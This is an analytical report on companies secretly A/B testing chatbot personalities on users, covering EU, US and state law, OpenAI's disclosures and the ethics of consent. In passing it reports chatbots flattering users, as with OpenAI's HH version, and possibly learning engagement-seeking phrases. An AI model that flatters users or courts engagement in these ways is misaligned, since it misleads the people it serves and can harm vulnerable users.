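A common view is that the Facebook affair taught companies to keep testing users but stop publishing the results. Companies do have an incentive to do this. KevinMD (2014) argued that the controversy would not have arisen if Facebook had studied its users' emotions for purely internal purposes, and that Facebook drew criticism because it tried to answer a general scientific question and published the result.

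Testing continued after the row over Facebook. LinkedIn's experiments began the following year, and Meta's and OpenAI's chatbot tests came later.

The evidence that publication declined is much weaker. OkCupid at first reacted to the criticism of Facebook by publishing more. Rudder's post revived a blog that, according to one reader, had been silent for three years. LinkedIn's results appeared in a leading journal, and Meta, Facebook's parent company, published results from its tests of AI characters. These examples show that companies didn't stop publishing altogether, but they can't show whether publication fell overall, because outsiders can't see the experiments that companies kept to themselves.

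Settling the question would require counting the user experiments that large platforms published before and after 2014 and comparing those counts with the number they ran. No such count is known, and only the companies know how many experiments they ran. Even a clear fall in publication could have other causes, such as commercial secrecy or stricter internal review. The Reddit case adds little evidence, because the people who gave up publication were academics under pressure from the forum they had studied. It does show that withholding a paper may not hide its contents, since Retraction Watch kept a copy of the draft and linked to it after the researchers withdrew public access.

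## What do data protection, consumer and AI laws require?

These laws mostly regulate how a company uses people's data, what it promises them, and whether its product causes them serious harm. For an ordinary chatbot, none of the main laws in the European Union, California or New York requires a company to get users' consent or outside approval before testing a new personality on them. A bill that US senators introduced several times would have required the largest platforms to get both, but Congress never passed it.

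### Manipulation under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. Article 5 bans a few practices, including the use of subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. This ban applies only if the technique aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A second ban, with the same harm threshold, covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to people's age, disability or social or economic situation.

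Both bans have applied since February 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, authorities have been able to enforce them since 2 August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The bans cover any use of a system, so they apply even if a company gives a version to only 1% of its users.

The European Commission published non-binding guidelines on the bans in February 2025. According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the bans can apply to a system that uses manipulative techniques even if nobody intended to deceive. This matters for sycophancy because a company can train a model to flatter people without planning to, as OpenAI apparently did with HH. But the guidelines generally exclude applications that are unlikely to cause significant harm. They also permit "lawful persuasion", which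 may appeal to emotions but explains the system's objectives and how it works. A company that keeps a test secret would find it hard to show that the test fits this description, though that alone would not make the test illegal.

A version with a slightly warmer greeting is clearly outside the ban, but one that encourages people to stop taking their medication could well be inside it. Versions that do a little harm to many people are harder to classify. For example, a version might make thousands of users less willing to apologise after a quarrel, the effect that Cheng and colleagues found. This would change people's behaviour, but a regulator would struggle to call one missing apology significant harm, and it is unclear whether thousands together would qualify.

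A breach would normally be hard to prove, because nobody knows what a user would have decided with a different chatbot. An A/B test can show how users' decisions differ on average between chatbots. If a company follows up on those decisions, it could therefore produce the best evidence against itself. It would produce very little evidence by counting only return visits.

### The AI Act's rules on consent to testing

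The AI Act has consent rules for testing "high-risk" systems in real-world conditions, in Articles 60 and 61. The company must get a public authority to approve its test plan. The test can last six months and be extended once for another six, and participants can leave at any time without giving a reason. Article 61, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires "freely-given informed consent" from participants before they take part. A test of chatbot personalities under these rules would look much like a university study.

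The AI Act's testing rules usually don't cover a general chatbot because it isn't high-risk. The high-risk category includes certain products that already need safety checks, such as some medical devices, and listed uses such as selecting job applicants, marking students' work and deciding who gets public benefits. The list doesn't include helping someone write a letter or get over a break-up. The rules are also meant for checking whether a system meets the Act's requirements before it reaches the market. Most tests of chatbot personalities take place on a chatbot that millions of people already use.

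The list does, however, include systems that infer emotions from biometric data, which can cover a person's voice. A voice assistant that detects sadness in a user's voice and becomes warmer could therefore be high-risk, while a system that infers sadness from typed words would not be. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression could also be high-risk if it counted as a medical device that needs an outside assessment.

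In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Articles 60 and 61 have applied since 2 August 2026, but the postponed rules include those that determine which systems are high-risk, so the consent duty probably has little practical effect yet.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the Act also exempts testing before a system reaches the market. This exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. One of the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose but create no legal duties, adds that any research and development should follow recognised ethical standards for scientific research.

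More immediately, the amendments changed who enforces the Act. When one company has built both the chatbot and the model behind it, as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have, only the Commission's AI Office can now enforce the Act against it, with a few exceptions. The AI Office's officials can inspect offices, copy records, question staff and order a company to keep documents. They could use these powers to obtain the results of a personality test if they knew it had taken place.

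### Data protection in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, affects these tests more directly, because almost all of them use personal data. A company needs a legal basis for each purpose it uses this data for. It could ask for consent, but then it would have to tell people about the test. It could also argue that it needs the data to fulfil its contract with users, but European data protection authorities have said that improving a service does not generally qualify.

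Most companies would therefore rely on "legitimate interests". The company must have a genuine interest and need the data to pursue it, and users' interests must not outweigh it. Counting how many people in each test group come back the next day should meet this test easily. Analysing what they wrote is harder to justify. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice doubted that product improvement could justify Facebook's collection of data on users' activity on other websites. It cited the scale of the collection and what users could reasonably expect. A chatbot company has a better case, since people sent it their messages themselves. But someone who asks for advice about her divorce may not expect the company to study how she responds to a new tone.

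A company that relies on legitimate interests also needs one of a short list of exceptions, such as the user's explicit consent, to use data about health, religion, sexual orientation and some other sensitive subjects. Emotions are not among these subjects, so "I'm furious with my sister" is usually ordinary personal data, while "my antidepressants aren't working" is health data. Any large collection of chats will contain both. In the Meta case, the court held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the stricter rule applies to the whole set. How strictly regulators will apply this to chatbots is unsettled.

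Legal restrictions on health data make it harder for a company to measure harm than to measure engagement. It can count return visits without reading any messages, but to find out whether a warmer version of a chatbot makes delusions worse, it has to search conversations for signs of mental illness, and the results are health data.

The 2026 amendments to the AI Act added an exception for detecting and correcting bias that is likely to affect people's health or safety. A company could argue that a personality which suits most users but harms those who are ill is biased against them, but this would stretch the usual meaning of bias. German law allows scientific research on health data without consent if the researcher's interests substantially outweigh those of the people concerned. To use that exception, the company would have to call its test scientific research, a label it has good reason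 to avoid under the American rules on research with people.

The GDPR's closest equivalent to ethical review is the data protection impact assessment. A company must write one before any processing likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms, and large-scale use of health data always requires one. Under European guidance, processing with two or more warning signs, such as new technology or vulnerable people, normally needs one too. A test that analyses the messages of 100,000 chatbot users would almost certainly need one.

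The assessment must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary, and set out the risks and safeguards. But the company writes it, doesn't have to publish it, and must consult the data protection authority only if a high risk would remain despite the safeguards. One assessment can also cover a set of similar operations, so the company may not need a new one for each test.

Users can object to processing based on legitimate interests, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. They can also ask for a copy of their data, which should show which version they received if the company has recorded it under their account. But few people will ask about a test they have never heard of, and an objection would only stop the company from analysing their data, not give them back the old personality.

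### Consumer law in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. Its health privacy law, HIPAA, covers doctors and insurers but not general chatbots, as King (2025) told a congressional committee in *Safeguarding Data Privacy and Well-Being for AI Chatbot Users*. That leaves the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, which enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices.

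A practice is unfair if it meets a three-part test:

- It causes substantial injury to consumers or is likely to.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
- Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

A secret test easily meets the second part, since people can't avoid something they don't know about. The first part is the main obstacle. In a 1980 policy statement, the FTC said that emotional effects would not ordinarily make a practice unfair, although a small harm to a large number of people could. Two weeks of slightly greater loneliness would probably not count, but a hospital stay after bad medication advice would. On the third part, the company would argue that its tests lead to better chatbots for everyone.

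A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something likely to affect their choices. Silence can be deceptive if it leaves a false impression. A company that advertised frank advice and then gave some users a flattering version would likely violate this standard, but one that had promised nothing might not. The rule is sensible for advertising, but it gives companies a reason to say as little as possible about how their chatbots will behave.

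The FTC has never publicly used either standard against an A/B test of this kind. In 2014 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complained to the FTC about Facebook's experiment with emotional posts, but no known penalty followed. King cites health cases against the therapy service BetterHelp, the prescription discount service GoodRx and the fertility app Flo, but these were about companies sharing people's data with others. BetterHelp had to pay $7.8 million.

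The FTC can also order companies to answer questions without accusing them of anything. On 11 September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies whose chatbots can act as companions: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how the companies make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they measure, test and monitor negative effects before and after release. It was particularly interested in children and teenagers.

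The FTC's announcement did not mention A/B tests or consent to them, but a full answer about testing would have to describe some of the methods companies use on live users. The public may wait years to learn anything from the answers. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and did not publish its staff's report until September 2024.

### State laws on chatbots

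California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers "companion chatbots", which are systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The law excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service. A general chatbot that remembers its users and comforts them could fall within the definition, although its maker might disagree.

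The operator must make clear that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think it was human. It also needs a published procedure for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm and for referring users at risk to crisis services. From July 2027, it must report each year how many referrals it made. People harmed by violations can sue for at least $1,000 for each one.

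Although these requirements don't specifically address experiments, they limit them, because the suicide procedure has to work in every version being tested. A company that tested a more agreeable version without checking how it responded to suicidal users would risk breaking the law. An early draft of SB 243 would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to keep their chatbots from encouraging more use, and to have regular outside audits. Legislators removed both provisions. The first would have directly affected tests that choose a personality by how often people return.

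New York's law, in force since November 2025, applies to AI companions that simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering users, asking them unprompted questions about their emotions and keeping up a conversation about personal matters. Operators must have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts. They must also remind users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The law does not stop a company from testing a flattering personality on New Yorkers without telling them.

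Other states followed in 2026. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, counted almost 100 chatbot bills in more than 30 states, and 16 of the bills had become law by the end of July. They mostly address dependence, self-harm and delusional thinking, and ten have specific provisions for minors. One reason for this focus is that a White House order discouraging burdensome state AI laws made an exception for child safety.

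JCOTS found documented harm among adults as well as minors, and saw no useful distinction between companion chatbots and general ones that people use for company. If it is right, a law that covers only products marketed as companions will miss many important tests of chatbot personalities. JCOTS also noted a lack of independent safety testing and incident reporting.

### Added duties for minors

Companies have more duties towards younger users. Under SB 243, an operator that knows a user is a minor must tell them they are talking to an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or encouraging sexual conduct. US federal law requires a parent's consent before an online service directed at children collects personal data from anyone under 13. In Germany, an online service that relies on consent to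 use data needs a parent to give or authorise that consent for anyone under 16. The AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities includes those due to age.

These duties give companies a strong reason to leave minors out of personality tests, but don't prohibit including them. A parent who consents to data collection when opening an account has not agreed to a particular experiment. Companies also have to know who is a minor, and a system that estimates age from behaviour will put some 15-year-olds in a test meant for adults.

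### The DETOUR Act

The Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction (DETOUR) Act was the US bill that dealt most directly with live tests. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Deb Fischer, a Republican, introduced it in 2019 and again in 2021 and 2023. It would have applied to online services with more than 100 million authenticated users in any 30-day period. ChatGPT would have been large enough, but many companion apps would not.

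The *DETOUR Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2021, would have prohibited large online companies from dividing users into groups for behavioural or psychological experiments without each person's informed consent. Accepting the terms of service would not have counted as consent. At least every 90 days, a company would have had to tell participants the general purpose of the experiments and tell the public about any meant to increase engagement. A review board, set up by the company but registered with the FTC, could have approved, changed or rejected each experiment. The company would have had to give the FTC the board members' names, pay and conflicts of interest.

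The bill defined an experiment very broadly, to cover the study of people's "overt or observable actions", which could include whether they click on a blue button or a green one. It had a safe harbour for small changes to style, layout or text, but this concerned manipulative design and did not clearly remove the duty to get consent. The American Action Forum, a think tank, objected that the bill would massively extend the FTC's authority.

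The U.S. Senate's *DETOUR Act* (2023) was much narrower than the 2021 version. It covered only research with interventions designed "to alter or manipulate the emotions of users". Users under 17 could not have consented, so companies could not have included them in such research. Tests of button colours would no longer have needed consent, but the need for consent would have depended on the company's purpose. Facebook's experiment with emotional posts would have needed consent under either version, and LinkedIn's experiment with suggested contacts probably only under the 2021 version. OpenAI could have argued that the later bill did not cover its test of HH, because it was trying to improve the model, not to affect anyone's emotions.

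Congress never voted the bill down, so its failure has no official explanation. A House version introduced in December 2020 died in committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB8975*. Another was among the papers for a House committee meeting a year later but did not become law. The last Senate version lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. The narrower definition suggests that the sponsors took the complaints about breadth seriously, but the narrower bill failed too. Members of both parties supported it, including John Thune, now the Senate majority leader, so partisan disagreement alone doesn't explain the outcome. Most bills die in committee, and this one may never have been a priority.

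There is no known successor, and later federal bills on chatbots have taken other approaches. The GUARD Act, introduced in October 2025, would require age checks and keep minors away from AI companions. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025, would allow people to sue over defective AI systems, which could include a harmful test version. As introduced, neither bill would require companies to ask users for consent to live tests or have the tests reviewed.

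### One test in California and Germany

Suppose an American company offers a general-purpose chatbot built on its own model and has 10 million adult users in California and 10 million in Germany. For two weeks, it gives a random 1% of users in each place (100,000 people) a warmer default personality. Software counts how often they return, and an automated classifier searches their conversations for signs of psychosis or suicidal thoughts. In laboratory tests, the new version agreed with users no more often than the old one.

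| Law | What it requires for this test | What it does not require |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No manipulation that is likely to cause significant harm | Consent, or approval of the test |
| GDPR | A legal basis, an exception for health data and an impact assessment | Consent to the new personality |
| FTC Act | No unfair injury and no misleading claims or omissions | Any check before the test starts |
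| SB 243 | A suicide procedure that works in both arms, if the chatbot counts as a companion | Any mention of the test to users |
| California privacy law | Notice of how the company uses data, and a risk assessment for sensitive data | A legal basis of the European kind |

The company could probably run this test lawfully in both places, although the classifier would cause difficulty in Germany. Without users' explicit consent, the company would need another exception for health data, and none fits well. Switching the classifier off would reduce the legal risk but make the test more dangerous for users. A better solution would be to ask German users for explicit consent to safety monitoring when they open an account, though the harm metric would not include those who refused.

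The company would not have to show the plan to any outsider in advance, or share its impact assessment unless the company itself concluded that a high risk remained. Users in both places might read in a privacy policy that the company uses their data to improve its products, but the company would not have to tell them that their chatbot had changed or that other people's had not.

The laboratory tests could be wrong, and the warmer version could agree more readily with people who describe delusions. If the company's model counts as having "systemic risk" under the AI Act, the company must report serious incidents to the AI Office, including deaths and serious harm to health. But it can report only the incidents it knows about. A man in Munich who stopped taking his medication during the test would have no reason to connect that decision with an experiment, and neither would his doctor. In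 California, the FTC would depend on a complaint from someone who noticed the change, or on an employee willing to talk.

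## What do AI companies tell users about their tests?

OpenAI tells users a fair amount about how it changes ChatGPT's personality, but very little about the tests behind those changes. It does not mention experiments in its terms of use or offer a way to opt out of them in any of its main documents for users. Meta has published much more detailed results from its tests of AI characters, but in a technical article for other developers.

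### The terms and the privacy policy

ChatGPT users in the United States agree to OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since 1 January. The terms let OpenAI use what people type, and the replies they get, to "provide, maintain, develop, and improve" its services. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* have almost the same clause. The American terms also let OpenAI change its services as part of their usual development. A lawyer could read either clause as covering an A/B test, but an ordinary user would see this only if they already knew about such tests. OpenAI warns users that other people may receive similar output, but not that other people may be using a different version of the chatbot.

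OpenAI promises users at least 30 days' notice before it changes its terms in ways that materially harm their interests. The promise doesn't cover changes to ChatGPT's personality, because those leave the terms the same. Another clause lets OpenAI use people's feedback "without restriction or compensation", so the forum user who resented comparing replies without pay had already agreed to this.

The terms also affect what people could find out after a test harmed them. Unless users opt out within 30 days of creating an account, most disputes go to a private arbitrator, and users cannot bring class actions. Each person would normally have to make a claim alone, after somehow discovering the test.

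The privacy policy comes closer to mentioning experiments. In its *US privacy policy* of 18 May 2026, OpenAI says it uses personal data to "improve and develop our Services and conduct research", among other purposes. It kept this clause in the 10 September update. OpenAI collects data on the features people use, the actions they take and their feedback on replies, which is enough to calculate return rates and thumbs ratings like those in the HH test. A careful reader could work out that OpenAI studies how people use ChatGPT, but not that it gives people different versions to see how their behaviour changes, because "conduct research" could equally mean analysing old conversations.

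OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated on 13 March 2026, explains how users can stop the company from training its models on their conversations. Once a user opts out, OpenAI will not train on their new conversations. It also doesn't train on Temporary Chats, and it excludes business accounts by default. None of these rules concerns tests, but a user who opts out of training could easily believe that they had also opted out of being studied. If OpenAI later assigns their account to a test group that gets a warmer personality, the company can't train on what they type, but the setting doesn't restore the old personality or prevent OpenAI from recording whether they return the next day.

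In October 2025 OpenAI said that ChatGPT would continue to tell users which model was active when they asked. That doesn't always identify the version being tested, because two versions can have the same public name. HH and the version it replaced, for example, were both GPT-4o, so a truthful answer would not have told users which one they had.

The table summarises what OpenAI's documents contain. "Not found" means that the documents listed have no answer, but OpenAI may have given one elsewhere.

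| Question | OpenAI | Document and date |
|---|---|---|
| Do the terms mention experiments? | Not found | Terms of use, January 2026 |
| Does the company tell users when it assigns them to a personality test? | Not found | Terms, privacy policy and release notes, January to October 2026 |
| Can users refuse tests? | Not found, though they can refuse training | Terms, January 2026, and data-use page, March 2026 |
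| Does it announce personality changes? | Yes, at least five times in five months | Model release notes, January to May 2026 |
| Does it publish test results? | Occasional findings, mostly without figures | Release notes, February and July 2026 |
| Does it describe outside review of its tests? | Not found | Terms, privacy policy and release notes, January to October 2026 |

The terms and policies of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and companion apps such as Replika have not been checked on these questions, so OpenAI may be either more open or less open than its competitors. Some of these companies have disclosed relevant information elsewhere. For example, Meta published an article on its AI characters, and Anthropic published figures on Claude's sycophancy, though those figures came from ordinary conversations, not from a comparison of test versions.

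### What a release note reveals

OpenAI has a commercial reason to announce changes of tone, because users have become attached to ChatGPT's personality and, as Axios reported, have "openly rebelled" when it changed. OpenAI announced several such changes in the first half of 2026. It made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational on 22 January and "more measured and grounded in tone" on 10 February. GPT-5.3 Instant, announced on 3 March, had fewer caveats, and on 16 March OpenAI reduced its teaser-style phrases, such as "You'll never believe…". On 28 May it made GPT-5.5 Instant more natural in everyday conversation.

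In the February entry, OpenAI says which model changed, when, and roughly how, but not why it made the model more measured only 19 days after making it more conversational. The January version may have proved too chatty, the calmer version may have won an A/B test, or the two changes may have been unrelated. If there was a test, OpenAI doesn't say in the entry how many people were in it, which measure decided it, or whether anyone checked how the new tone affected people in distress.

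The cause of the March change matters more, but OpenAI did not explain it. A phrase like "You'll never believe…" invites the user to send another message. If the model learned to use such phrases because OpenAI rewarded longer conversations, that would be evidence that the company's methods were pushing ChatGPT towards engagement. The model could also have learned them from advertising in its training data.

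An OpenAI entry dated 4 February 2026 explicitly mentions experiments. The entry is about how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasons before answering, not about personality, and OpenAI wrote it partly to correct a mistake.

| Subject | What OpenAI disclosed | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | "Ongoing experiments" guide the default thinking time | How many there are, and how many users are in them |
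| Reason for the change | Users prefer faster responses | How OpenAI measured this preference |
| Size of the change | It cut the Standard setting on 10 January and again, slightly, on 3 February | How much thinking time the model lost |
| Quality | It wants the best balance between quality and speed | Whether the faster answers had more errors |
| Mistake | It also cut the Extended setting by accident, and restored it on 4 February | How it noticed, and whether it told affected users directly |

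People choose the Extended setting for more careful answers, but for 25 days they got less thinking than before. A woman who used it in January to check a contract could learn from this entry that the answer might have been less thorough than usual, and ask again. If her answer had come from a more agreeable test version, she would have no such entry to consult.

OpenAI has sometimes disclosed more than this. In June 2025 it withdrew an update to its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it. The update was meant to improve the length of the model's replies, but OpenAI told users that automated monitoring had detected an increase in "content flags". It didn't define these flags or say how large the increase was. OpenAI could give users a similar explanation when it stops a test early.

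OpenAI has also used its *ChatGPT release notes*, a separate page about the product, to tell people when their versions differ. In September 2026, it announced that "some users" would see animated dots and a Snake game while they waited for an image. Six days later, it changed a default setting for health data, on the grounds that more than 70% of users of its health feature had already chosen the new setting. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5 Instant Mini in July, it wrote that testing had shown stronger personalisation and fewer factual issues, but gave no numbers.

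The product notes for the second half of the year contain little about tone. Free and Go users got a new default model, GPT-5.6 Luna, in August and another, GPT-6 Luna, in October. A new model usually has a somewhat different manner, but neither entry describes it. OpenAI may have described it in its launch posts.

Companies also publish system cards, which describe how they tested a model and what risks they found. But a change of personality may not get its own card. When OpenAI launched o3-pro in 2025, it referred readers to the existing card for o3 because the two used the same underlying model. A company could treat a new system prompt the same way, even though the prompt may change how the chatbot responds to someone who is upset.

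### What the Model Spec and the constitution commit companies to

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a long description of how they want their models to behave. Both documents contain rules on flattery and dependence that readers can use to judge a personality, even one the company is only testing.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec the company's "formal framework for model behavior". The Spec's rules have different levels of authority, and no instruction can override those at the highest, or "root", level. In October 2025, OpenAI added a root-level section called "Respect real-world ties". It discourages language that could make people isolated or emotionally reliant on the chatbot, and gives examples about emotional closeness, relationship advice and loneliness.

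A year later OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, more capable models need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A chatbot that made its users less able to make decisions on their own would fail that standard.

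In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the two versions of the Spec line by line. According to a passage he quotes, a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails its users where they most need it. In the Spec's example, a user might later regret sending an angry email. ChatGPT can raise that possibility but should leave the decision to the user.

This example resembles that of the woman with the resignation email. Under the Spec, ChatGPT could tell her briskly or warmly to wait a day, but it should not call the email brave and urge her to send it tonight. OpenAI would therefore break its own rules if it deliberately tested that last reply on her. It could, however, test the brisk reply against the warm one without telling her and still follow those rules.

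The Spec gives less guidance on smaller differences. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show the model what to do in difficult cases. OpenAI also retired much of its detailed style guidance, only a year after expanding the guidance on ChatGPT's default personality. The removed material included instructions to be curious and to love humanity, though Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity was never a matter of style. The removals leave outsiders with fewer published standards for judging a change of tone.

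In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to avoid sycophancy and not to encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but Claude shouldn't assume this if they have said they want to become a better programmer. To apply this standard to a live test, a company would have to ask users what they thought of their reliance on the chatbot.

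Both documents are mainly about how a model should treat people, not about how its maker may experiment on them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) does mention tests, but the rule that Mowshowitz quotes is about tests of the model. It requires GPT to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when it appears to be in a simulation or an evaluation. The Spec comes closest to discussing live tests when it states the aim to "iteratively deploy models", which means releasing them in successive versions. Users who read this can expect ChatGPT to change, but they aren't told that someone else may have a different version on the same day.

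These documents also describe intended behavior, which models such as HH don't always follow. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before launches, but the Spec doesn't show whether a particular version passed.

OpenAI describes a method on its alignment blog that could fill this gap. An automated grader (GPT-5 Thinking) reads the Spec, a conversation and a rubric for the rule in question, then scores the model's reply from 1 to 7. It does this five times, and OpenAI converts the median score to a pass or a fail, so one stray score doesn't decide the result.

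Before a live test, OpenAI could run every version through this grader and publish the share of each version's replies that passed the rules on sycophancy. Readers would know whether one version flattered people more, without knowing who had received it. They would have to trust one OpenAI model to judge another, although the company compares the grader with human raters and reviews disagreements by hand. A good score also wouldn't show how months of conversation affect users.

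### Why companies keep quiet

The best argument for not telling users about a test is that disclosure can spoil the results, because people who know that they have a more flattering chatbot will probably discount its praise. This is a good reason to hide which version someone has until the test ends, but not to hide that the company runs tests. Patients in a drug trial, for example, know that they may get a placebo but not whether they got one.

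A general notice about A/B tests may not affect users' behaviour much. The plain AI label in the experiment with warning labels had no detectable effect, but that experiment didn't include a notice about A/B tests. A company could find out by showing the notice to half of its users and comparing the two groups.

Announcing a test can also reveal a company's plans to its rivals. If OpenAI announced that it was testing a warmer voice for teenagers, for example, Google would learn what OpenAI was planning. But this matters much less once the new version is out, because competitors can use it themselves. OpenAI already describes many changes of tone on the day it makes them, and Meta published its results for a series of versions in one article. That article doesn't prove that every company could do this without hurting its business, but it makes commercial secrecy a weak excuse for never publishing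 anything.

Another objection is that people ignore notices. Most users click through cookie banners without reading them, and a company that runs dozens of tests at once could soon lead them to dismiss its notices too. It could avoid this by leaving out tests of button colours and listing only the personality tests each account has been in, with dates and short descriptions, on a page in the user's settings. It could add each test after it ended, so that the list would not affect the results.

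Hardly anyone would look at a page listing the past tests they had been part of, but it would still be useful. It would only need to let people find out afterwards what had happened to them, not protect them during a conversation as a warning label must. A woman whose brother became deluded in March could check, with his permission, whether he had been talking to an experimental version of the chatbot at the time. A journalist could ask readers to compare their lists.

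Learning about a test could itself upset someone. A person who already believes a company is manipulating them might take a message about an experiment as confirmation. A general explanation shown to everyone when they open an account would be less alarming than a personal message in the middle of a crisis, and only people who looked for the list of past tests would see it.

Companies also have a less respectable reason not to disclose tests. Disclosure invites criticism, as Facebook and OkCupid discovered. That criticism harms a company, but it gives users no reason to prefer silence. Better notices would not by themselves settle whether accepting the terms could ever count as consent to a test.

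### Independent data on how people use chatbots

Outsiders could in principle learn about tests by collecting conversations from users, but at present they mostly depend on data that companies choose to release. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, updated in October 2026, draws on a sample of messages sent from personal accounts between July 2024 and September 2026. It covers where people use ChatGPT and what they use it for, at work and elsewhere.

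Academic studies often depend on company data too. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing together accounted for nearly 80% of conversations. Self-expression made up a relatively small share. Such figures help show how many people a change of tone might affect emotionally, but even a small share of ChatGPT's conversations can involve millions of people.

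The AI Observatory aims to provide an independent source of information on how people use AI. Guo reports in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* that researchers from MIT, Stanford and other institutions combined seven existing datasets of conversations, all collected with users' consent. Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral student who co-leads the project, said there is "no independent source to corroborate" the companies' own reports. Her co-lead, Shayne Longpre, said that no single company's report gives a full account.

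The Observatory has 24,521 conversations from 2023 to 2025 between about 5,000 people and 52 models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. With these, researchers can compare how people use different companies' chatbots, which no company can do from its own records alone. They could also compare how readily the models agree with people.

The collection is much too small to reveal a typical A/B test. It averages about 470 conversations per model, spread over up to three years, and only about 96 users per model if each person is counted once. In the earlier example of return visits, even 10,000 users in each arm were too few. People who agree to share their conversations may also differ from those who don't, especially if they leave out the most personal ones.

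Even a far larger collection would be hard to use for this purpose unless researchers knew which version of the chatbot had written each reply. They might notice that ChatGPT was flattering some people more than others in the same week, but those people might have asked different questions or chosen different settings. Companies could easily solve this. ChatGPT users can already export their history, and OpenAI could attach a code for the exact version to every reply in the export. If enough people then donated their histories, researchers could compare the versions in a test after it ended, even if OpenAI never published the results.

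## Should users be asked for consent?

The need for consent depends on whether the company has reason to think one version is worse for users. When it compares two plausible tones, it can reasonably include people who have seen a clear notice and have not opted out. When one version flatters people more, the company should ask each participant first. If it only wants to know whether flattery brings people back, it should not run the test.

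### The case for asking

Suppose a man is warm to half of his friends for two weeks and brisk with the rest, to see which group phones him more often. A friend in the warm half might enjoy the two weeks and still feel used when she finds out. He did her no harm, but he used her conversations to answer his own question without giving her a say. This is why research ethics treats consent as a matter of respect, and why a company can't answer the objection to testing without consent just by showing that its test was safe.

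People can consent to a test only if they know about it and can refuse it. OpenAI's terms of service don't provide for telling users about tests or letting them refuse, so accepting the terms isn't consent.

Not knowing about a test also matters more with a chatbot than with most products. A shopper who sees a green button loses nothing by not knowing that other shoppers see a blue one. A woman who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband judges the advice partly by how it sounds. If she asked her sister, she would know from experience whether her sister tends to take her side, and could allow for it. She can't do this with a chatbot whose manner changed overnight, because she sees only one version and has no reason to suspect there is another.

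### The case against requiring it

Companies change chatbots for all their users without asking them, as OpenAI did several times in early 2026. Arguably, a company that may give either of two versions to everyone shouldn't need permission to give each version to half its users and find out which is better. Michelle Meyer, the ethicist who led the response to critics of Facebook's experiment, has used the term "A/B illusion" for the tendency to object to such a test but not to giving everyone either version.

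Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, give the example of Pearson Education, which randomly assigned schools to versions of its teaching software with or without messages encouraging students. The press criticised Pearson for experimenting on students. Nobody is known to have complained about the earlier software, which had no messages, and probably nobody would have complained if Pearson had added them for everyone. The students who got no messages attempted more problems, so if Pearson had followed its instincts instead of running the test, it might have given every student the worse version.

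In a talk on the same research, Meyer (2019) went further and argued that businesses, schools and health systems often have "an ethical obligation to experiment", because they impose policies on people who can't easily avoid them. A bad chatbot does less damage in a test on 1% of users than in a release to all of them. But this justifies a test only if the company measures the damage. OpenAI's test of HH measured approval and return visits instead, so it didn't protect users.

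Requiring consent can also hide harm. Meyer and colleagues expect people who dislike experiments to volunteer less often and drop out more. Suppose 2% of users would react badly to a warmer chatbot. A random group of 100,000 would include 2,000 of them. If the company instead invites those 100,000 people to volunteer, and 5% of the 2,000 accept compared with 20% of everyone else, the test will have 19,700 participants, of whom 100 would react badly. That is about 0.5%, a quarter of the true rate. The company might then release the warmer version to everyone, including those who had avoided it by declining the test.

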